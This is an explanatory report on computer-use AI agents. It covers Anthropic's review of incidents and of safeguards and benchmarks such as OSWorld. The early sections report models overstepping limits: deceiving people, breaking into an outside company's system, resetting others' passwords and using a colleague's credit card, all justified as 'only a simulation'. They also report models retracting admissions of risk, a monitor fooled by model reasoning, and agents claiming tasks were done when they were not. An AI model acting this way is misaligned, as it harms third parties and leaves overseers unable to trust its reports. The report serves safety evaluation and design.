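Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. An automated auditor ran it and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside company's system, in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Some older models also had lower rates, including Opus 4.7 at 22%, so Mythos 5 is more an exception than part of a steady trend.

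The rates are hard to apply to ordinary use, because the situation was designed to cause trouble and nobody knows how often similar ones arise. The July review found only six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure the models' inclinations, because in most of the 141,006 runs the model probably never had both an open connection and a task it couldn't finish. The search also missed the fourth incident.

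The replication is also hard to interpret because, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly written that at least part of the situation was fake. If an agent recognises a test, its behaviour there may be weak evidence of what it would do on a real bank's website. But models can also reach that conclusion when it is false, as in the original incidents.

Anthropic searched its training data and found a version of this problem in tasks where models operate software through its screen. Some of these tasks were faulty and couldn't be completed properly. Mythos 5 sometimes responded by making up data or resetting other people's passwords, and justified this by saying that the website was only a mock-up. In one case it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, reasoning that it was in a sandbox. Behaviour like this appeared in about 0.025% of its training episodes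 and became less common as training went on, so training doesn't seem to have rewarded it consistently. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of the faulty tasks.

If a model practises almost entirely on imitation websites, guessing that it is in a simulation will nearly always be correct, and the model may carry that assumption into real use. One remedy is to train the model on deliberately impossible tasks and reward it only for accepting failure. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers this a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

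### Would better information have been enough?

There is good evidence that these were mistakes about state. Mythos 5 abandoned its original route when it had a plain statement that the system was live. The research model always backed off when its reasoning began from the fact that the company was real. If Anthropic had described the environment correctly, or if the connection had been closed as intended, the incidents might not have happened.

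The models already had a great deal of information, and giving them more often changed what they wrote without changing what they did. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target and attacked anyway. It had no good reason to think it had permission, and it rarely checked. When the researchers asked who had authorised it to access a real company's system, it answered every time that nobody had.

Mythos 5 also had reason to stop if it was merely unsure. Let p be the probability that the target is real, D the damage if it is, and G the benefit of continuing. Continuing makes sense only if

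G > p · D

In one replay, the model put p at 5%. It should then have continued only if finishing the exercise was worth more than a twentieth of the damage a real attack would do, and it is hard to believe the exercise was worth that much. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less and carried on. More generally, when they asked this question after the model had admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or reduced its actions in 7%.

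The July account was therefore incomplete rather than wrong. A false statement about the environment initiated the problem, but a careful agent would have stopped well before it was certain. Relying on unambiguous information is also impractical in such cases, because the people who would have to supply it are the ones who are mistaken. Anthropic and its partner both believed that the model had no internet access, so they could hardly have told it otherwise.

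This is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and the company says its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agreement covers an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. It gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information.

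### Confirmation, undo and limited permissions

The usual safeguards are to have a person approve risky actions, to make actions reversible, and to restrict what the agent can do. How well they work depends on the cause of the harm.

| Safeguard | The agent has the wrong object | The agent doesn't ask whether to act | The agent explains away evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Helps if the person sees exactly what will change | Helps if the user hasn't thought of the problem, but not if the user insists | Weak if the person relies on the agent's explanation |
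| Undo | Helps if the copy is out of the agent's reach | Helps with edits, but not with sent money or messages | Rarely covers other people's systems |
| Limited permissions | Blocks changes outside the permitted area | Limits the size of the harm | Helps if someone has tested that the limits hold |

A confirmation can fail because the person approves a description and the agent then does something else. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user recalls approving the agent's proposed fix. The agent then deleted about 128 gigabytes, mostly from the desktop. According to the agent's explanation, the command was meant to remove one leftover folder, but misplaced quotation marks split the folder's name.

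The harness should therefore build the confirmation from the command's actual effect. In the case of the linked folders, "Clear the test mirror?" would have sounded harmless, while "Delete 55,550 files, including 48,218 outside the mirror?" would have stopped almost anyone. Counting the affected files requires checks before execution like those described earlier. In the bank case, the confirmation should show the payee and amount from the form, because "Send the payment to Robert?" would not have revealed that the agent was about to send the entire balance.

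If a user has asked for something harmful or self-defeating, confirming it with a simple "Yes" only repeats the request. A user who thinks that opening confidential files to everyone will protect the files will probably press "Yes". The confirmation prompt has to include the reason for doubt. o4-mini had already written a reason, and the harness could have shown it before running the command.

When an agent has reasoned its way to a false belief, its explanation can mislead the person or program that reviews its actions. Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when the model's reasoning was left out, but only about 1% when it was included, apparently because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The reasoning was helpful in the research model's case, because the monitor would probably have missed that run if the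 model hadn't eventually written down the harm it had caused. A reviewer could judge the actions before reading the explanation.

When nobody catches a mistake in time, the user can sometimes still undo it. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. He recovered the files through Dropbox, which keeps copies on its own servers. The developer with the linked folders also had a record of earlier versions, but it was on the same computer and the agent destroyed it along with the files. The command in the Cursor case bypassed the Recycle Bin, so the user had to rely on separate backups.

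A rough formula shows why the location of the copy matters. If an agent makes a harmful change with probability h, a confirmation catches a share c of these, and undo recovers a share u of the loss D from the rest, the expected loss is

h · (1 − c) · (1 − u) · D

With c at 0.8 and u at 0.9, the two safeguards together remove 98% of the expected loss. The formula assumes that undo works equally well on the mistakes that get past the confirmation. If the same command can delete both the files and the backup, u may be close to zero in the cases where undo matters most.

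Many actions can't be undone. The repository removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, but 15 systems had already installed it. A bank transfer can also be irreversible, though a bank could hold each of an agent's payments for an hour so that the user could cancel it. The delay would help little if the user never checked the pending payments.

Permissions limit what an agent can do without relying on its judgment. If the operating system had given the agent read-only access to the live files, the agent couldn't have deleted them through the junctions. A written instruction to leave the originals alone didn't protect them. At the bank, the user could allow only payments of up to 100 euros to existing payees. An agent that misunderstood a request could still send 100 euros to the wrong existing payee, but it couldn't empty the account.

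Someone also has to check that the restriction is in place. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. The models' instructions described a restriction that didn't exist, and neither company found out until Anthropic's review in July.

The research model's behaviour suggests one more safeguard, which is to give the agent a way to stop. Its original target had shut down, so it couldn't complete the exercise, and it searched elsewhere. In a later experiment, the researchers gave it a command for ending an impossible task and assured it there would be no penalty. In every replay, it used the command within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had a similar command from the start. It tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's harness kept the command from working, and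 the model eventually broke into another organisation's computer.

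## Measuring whether an agent is reliable

Suppose an agent changes a standing order correctly in nine runs out of ten. The tenth run might fail by chance, or the agent might fail every time a payment has an end date. When it fails, the agent might leave the order unchanged or cancel a different one. Researchers measure these differences separately, and an agent can do well on one measure and badly on another.

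| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Click accuracy | Clicks that land in the target's box on a single screenshot | Whether the click was the right action, and whether it worked |
| Step accuracy | Actions that match a recorded correct action | Other valid actions, and how the agent copes with its own mistakes |
| Task success | Runs that end in the required state | Side effects that nobody wrote a check for |
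| Success in all of k runs | Tasks that the agent completes in every one of k attempts | Faults too rare to appear in k attempts |
| Drop between paired conditions | The fall in success when one thing changes, such as a fault on the site | How good the agent was to begin with |
| Overreach | Runs in which the agent changes data it had to leave alone | Damage to anything outside the protected data |

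Researchers usually measure step accuracy on recordings. The agent gets the recorded screen at every step, even if its previous answer was wrong, so it never has to continue from its own error.

Task success can hide damage. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), XLANG Lab's paper on its benchmark of long desktop tasks, describes an agent that could upload a project to GitLab as requested but leak a secret key in one of its files. Another agent found that the computer had about 398 megabytes of disk space free, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

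### What 99% per step amounts to

A high click score is weak evidence that an agent can complete a long task, because errors of any kind accumulate in the same way as the silent failures described earlier. Tasks average roughly 30 tool calls on the original OSWorld and 318 on OSWorld 2.0. If each step succeeds independently 99% of the time and the agent never repairs an error, it completes 30 steps 74% of the time and 318 steps about 4% of the time. At GPT-6 Astra's 92.7% accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, the chance of 30 correct clicks in a row would be only 10%, though most clicks in ordinary work are easier than the ones in that benchmark.

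This calculation's prediction depends on how we measure task length. The strongest agents in the *OSWORLD 2.0* paper completed 79% to 83% of the original tasks. If we extend those rates from 30 tool calls to 318, they predict 8% to 14% on the new tasks, which is consistent with the 13.9% that Claude Opus 4.7 completed when it made one call at a time. But the median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person 48 times as long as the median original task. If we measure length in human time, a success rate of 80% on the original tasks predicts about 0.002% on the new ones.

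An agent that recovered from four in five of its errors would complete 318 steps 53% of the time instead of 4%. Current agents seem to make little use of recovery. In the same paper, the models spent less than 7% of their activity on recovery and repair.

Errors aren't independent, either. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten, but on the tenth it gets 10% of the steps wrong because it misunderstands the program's date picker. Its average step accuracy is still 99%, yet it completes about 90% of 318-step tasks, instead of the 4% it would complete if errors were independent. Two agents with the same step accuracy can therefore have very different success rates.

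### OSWorld results in 2026

The original OSWorld benchmark has 369 desktop tasks, each with a script that checks the result. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page, the best model at first completed 12.24% of the tasks, while people completed over 72%. In July 2025 the lab repaired faulty tasks and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results dated August 7, lists Intelligence-Indeed Agent first at 90.2%. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% with a limit of 100 steps. A table by R&D World (2026), based on Anthropic's documents, lists Fable 5 at 85.0%. The median task takes a person only about two minutes.

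Agents now score higher than people did on this benchmark, but they don't outperform people on every operating system. Tasks in the first release of *OS-Omni* took people an average of 67.5 steps. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 68.5% of them, compared with 77.3% for people. The three strongest models beat people on Linux, but the best result on iPhone tasks was 41.7%, 33.5 percentage points below the human rate.

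The median OSWorld 2.0 task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark reports a completion score and a partial score. According to Epoch AI, there are about 27 checkpoints per task, and an agent completes a task only if it passes all of them. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints it passes. The table gives results from the paper and from Steel.dev's list as of late November 2026.

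| System | Tasks completed | Partial score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June 2026 |
| Simular's Sai | 28.25% | 73.0% | Simular, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, also a co-author |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on a subset that works offline |

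The rows come from different versions of the benchmark and different settings, so small differences between their scores mean little. With 108 tasks, a score of 41.7% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

The two scores can also rank systems differently. Sai has a higher partial score than Muse Spark but completes fewer tasks. Sai completed 28.25% of the tasks according to Simular's own figures, but *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported its partial score as a success rate and concluded that roughly three-quarters of the tasks could run without human intervention.

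The scores are further evidence that errors cluster. If Claude Opus 4.8 had passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed about one task in 11 million. It completed one in five, so it must have passed nearly all the checkpoints on some tasks and failed many on others.

Longer tasks were still harder. In XLANG Lab's June runs, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models plotted completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

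### Running the same task again

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Let pᵢ be the chance that the agent completes task i in one run. Over N tasks,

average success = (1/N) · Σ pᵢ

success in all of k runs = (1/N) · Σ pᵢᵏ

Suppose the average is 80% and k is 5. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task will complete 33% of the tasks in all five runs. An agent that always completes 80% of the tasks and never completes the rest will score 80% on the same measure. The second agent is easier to use safely, because its user can learn which tasks not to give it.

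There is little published evidence on which pattern is more common. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) reports that weaker models fail consistently across repeated runs, which is closer to the second pattern. Its test had 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. They lost points mostly by misreading values on the page, and usually reported the work as done anyway. A misread figure in a payment could therefore go unnoticed even with the strongest models.

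Leaderboards often don't show how consistently an agent performs. Yutori lists a standard deviation of 0.0 for Claude Fable 5, but only because there was a single run. Steel.dev notes that Anthropic's OSWorld 2.0 figure for Claude Opus 5 is an average of five runs, whereas Google's figure for Gemini 4 Argon is the best of three.

A few successful repeats are also weak evidence that an agent is reliable. After five successes in five runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is still 45%. With the same bound, which SafeGround uses, it takes about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and even that may be too high for an agent that sends money.

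### Matching a recording, checking the data or asking a judge

All of these measures depend on deciding whether an agent did the right thing. The easiest method is to compare each action with one that a person recorded. This requires no working application, but it penalises an agent that takes another valid route, and the recording may be wrong.

Leung, Xi and Zuo (2025), in *AndroidControl-Curated*, checked the recordings in AndroidControl, a benchmark of phone use. The benchmark originally required a click at or very near the recorded point, and they first changed this rule to accept any click inside the same control. They then collected the samples that three strong models had all failed, had a language model propose corrections, and had experts review a large random sample of the corrections.

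They found three kinds of error. Some labels were wrong, such as a swipe to the left on a page that already showed the search results the user wanted. Some tasks were unclear. Others had several valid actions. For example, when the task was to look for a venison goulash recipe, the recording accepted only typing, although the agent might first have to click the search bar. These are the success rates on the harder half of the benchmark:

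| Model | Original | New rule for clicks | Corrected labels too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1-7B | 46.3% | 53.2% | 57.5% |
| Infi-GUI-R1 | 59.0% | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 61.2% | 71.7% | 76.5% |

The new, looser rule for clicks probably explains most of Infi-GUI-R1's first gain, because that model's click accuracy rose from 57.0% to 69.5%. Qwen3-VL-235B's click accuracy barely changed, while its rate of choosing the right type of action rose from 67.3% to 82.9%. The click rule shouldn't affect that rate, so it can't explain Qwen3-VL-235B's gain, and something else must have changed between the two tests.

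The corrections were also one-sided because Leung and colleagues reviewed only samples that the three models had failed. They could find labels that caused correct answers to be marked wrong, but not labels that caused wrong answers to be marked correct. The number of errors is uncertain, since the paper gives the flawed share as about 30% in one place and over 70% in another.

The second way of scoring is to inspect the final state, as OSWorld's scripts and BreakingWeb do. This accepts any sequence of actions that produces a correct result, but someone has to anticipate which results are correct. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task that requires the shortest walking route. A script that checks only the stops would also accept a driving route. A script can be too strict as well, and reject a correct document because of a harmless difference in formatting.

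The third method is to have a language model judge the run. Judges can assess qualities that are hard to script, such as whether an email suits its recipient, but they also make mistakes. In OSWorld 2.0, they determine 11.53% of the total score and at most half of the score for any task. OSWorld 2.0 accepted a judge's prompt only after it had reliably separated correct results from similar-looking wrong ones.

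Judges can also score an agent's intermediate steps. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) describes a benchmark that divides over 300 tasks into more than 2,800 subgoals, with judges checked against human annotations. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on this benchmark and 83.4% on OSWorld. An agent may reach the right result without meeting every subgoal, so the lower score doesn't mean that the agent is less capable than its final results suggested. The subgoals are more useful for finding where a run went wrong.

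### A judge that inspects the environment for harm

A judge that reads only the transcript can miss harm. Suppose an agent emails a confidential presentation to the group the user named, but the group includes someone outside the company. The transcript looks harmless because the problem is visible only in the group's membership list.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) tests whether a judge does better when it can inspect the environment. One judge reads the transcript and the agent's final message. A second uses the same model and the same definition of harm, but can only query the files, accounts and other data the agent left behind. The paper then combines the two, counting a run as harmful if either judge flags it.

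The runs came from two environments in DecodingTrust-Arena, where agents stole data or damaged files, and from OS-Harm, a set of human-labelled desktop runs. The table covers the runs on which both judges gave a verdict.

| | Harms caught, DecodingTrust-Arena (66) | Harms caught, OS-Harm (61) | False alarms, OS-Harm (86 harmless runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 53% | 67% | 6 |
| Environment only | 91% | 64% | 14 |
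| Either judge | 94% | 77% | 15 |

The judges missed different harms. If an agent deletes a file, a judge that sees only the final state may not know the file existed, but the transcript contains the deletion command. If an agent obeys a planted instruction without changing anything, the final state also shows nothing wrong.

Whether the extra alarms are acceptable depends on how common harm is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs are harmful. At the OS-Harm rates, the transcript judge would catch 67 of the 100 harmful runs and wrongly flag about 690 others. The two judges together would catch 77 and wrongly flag about 1,730. Using both could be worthwhile in a test before release, where people can review every alarm, but it would be a heavy burden in daily use. Some of the false alarms may be real harms that the OS-Harm labellers missed, because they worked from the transcripts.

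A single judge given both kinds of evidence did worse than two separate judges. On OS-Harm, the single judge caught 69% of the harms. It made about half as many queries as the judge that had only the environment (12.6 per run, compared with 24.1), apparently because the transcript already described what had happened. Similarly, the monitor flagged far fewer of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning.

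The study used one agent model per environment and didn't repeat the judgments to see whether they were stable. It proposes running the environment judge once over a set of tests and turning the harms it finds into fixed checks, which take less compute.

### One failed run with two labels

Once a run has failed, developers want to know why. Choi, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough*, sort failures into four types:

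| Type | What goes wrong | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | The agent misunderstands the goal, the next step or what counts as success | It fills in the form and stops without saving |
| Visual state misunderstanding | It misreads the current screen | It takes 2540 in the Amount field for 40 |
| Hidden operation blindness | It doesn't find an operation that appears only after another action | It never opens the menu that contains "Edit" |
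| Grounding error | It picks the right target but misses it | It clicks just below the Amount field |

A language model assigned the labels from records of runs by GPT-5.4-mini, and a run could get more than one. On OSWorld, the labels applied to 82.6%, 73.1%, 67.1% and 27.5% of failed runs, in the order of the table. These shares add up to about 250%, so failed runs had about 2.5 labels on average. The paper calls hidden operation blindness the dominant type on OSWorld, although two other types were more common.

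The results also depended on the benchmark. On WebForge, a set of web tasks, grounding errors appeared in 70.0% of cases and hidden operation blindness in 8.0%. A developer who looked only at WebForge would try to make the model select its targets more accurately, while OSWorld's results would lead them to work on its planning.

The agent that typed 40 after the existing 25, pressed Save and reported success failed in a way that fits two of Choi and colleagues' categories. They list "assuming a failed action succeeded" under cognitive failure, and wrongly inferring that a form has already changed under visual state misunderstanding. The first label suggests training the agent to verify its work, and the second suggests giving it a sharper screenshot. Under BreakingWeb's rules, the same run is a belief failure. That label is easier to apply consistently because applying it requires only the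 agent's final report and the stored data, but it doesn't identify the typing error that started the problem.

Overlapping labels make it harder to tell whether a change to an agent helped. When Choi and colleagues added full screenshots from earlier runs to the model's input, cognitive failures fell to 75.0% and hidden operation blindness rose to 78.8%. The screenshots may have caused both changes, but the judge may also have labeled similar mistakes differently in some runs.

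*OSWORLD 2.0* more cautiously assesses the effect of difficulties built into its tasks, such as a message that arrives halfway through. It marks each run as handled, blocked or untested. A run is untested if the agent found a way around the difficulty or failed before reaching it, so that unrelated mistakes aren't attributed to the difficulty.

### When people choose between two agents

None of these scores directly measures whether people find an agent useful. In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), people wrote their own tasks. Two unnamed agents attempted each task on identical computers, and the person watched the recordings, chose the better agent and marked whether each had done the task correctly. After filtering, the study had 2,201 votes from 1,058 people on 12 agents.

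The votes determine an Elo rating for each agent, as in chess. If one agent's rating is Δ points higher than another's, the chance that a person prefers it is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 1167. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was second at 1140, so people would prefer Claude Sonnet 4 over it about 54% of the time. UI-TARS-1.5 was third at 1092, although it ranked above Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OSWorld.

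CoAct-1, which can write code as well as click, fell further. Its reported score on OSWorld-Verified was 60.1%, the best result at the time. In the arena, people marked 41.8% of its runs as correct. It came fifth, though its exact position is uncertain because it had only 110 votes. Wang and colleagues found that it often used code for tasks that were easier to do by clicking.

The paper calls these changes striking, but the order was not completely different. Of the five agents it compared directly, the same one came first on both OSWorld and the arena, and the same one came last. OSWorld seems to separate strong agents from weak ones fairly well, but it is a poor guide to the order of agents with similar scores. Agents may also succeed much more often on OSWorld than on requests that users write themselves. Those requests were often vague, and many had no single correct result.

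People's preferences also depend on things other than reliability. Correctness influenced the votes most, but people also liked agents that recovered from mistakes or made sensible progress before failing. Agents that asked one or two questions won more often than those that asked none or many. When both agents were correct, speed made no consistent difference. The voters judged recordings of test computers, where mistakes didn't affect them, and they might have valued caution more if the agent had been moving their own money.
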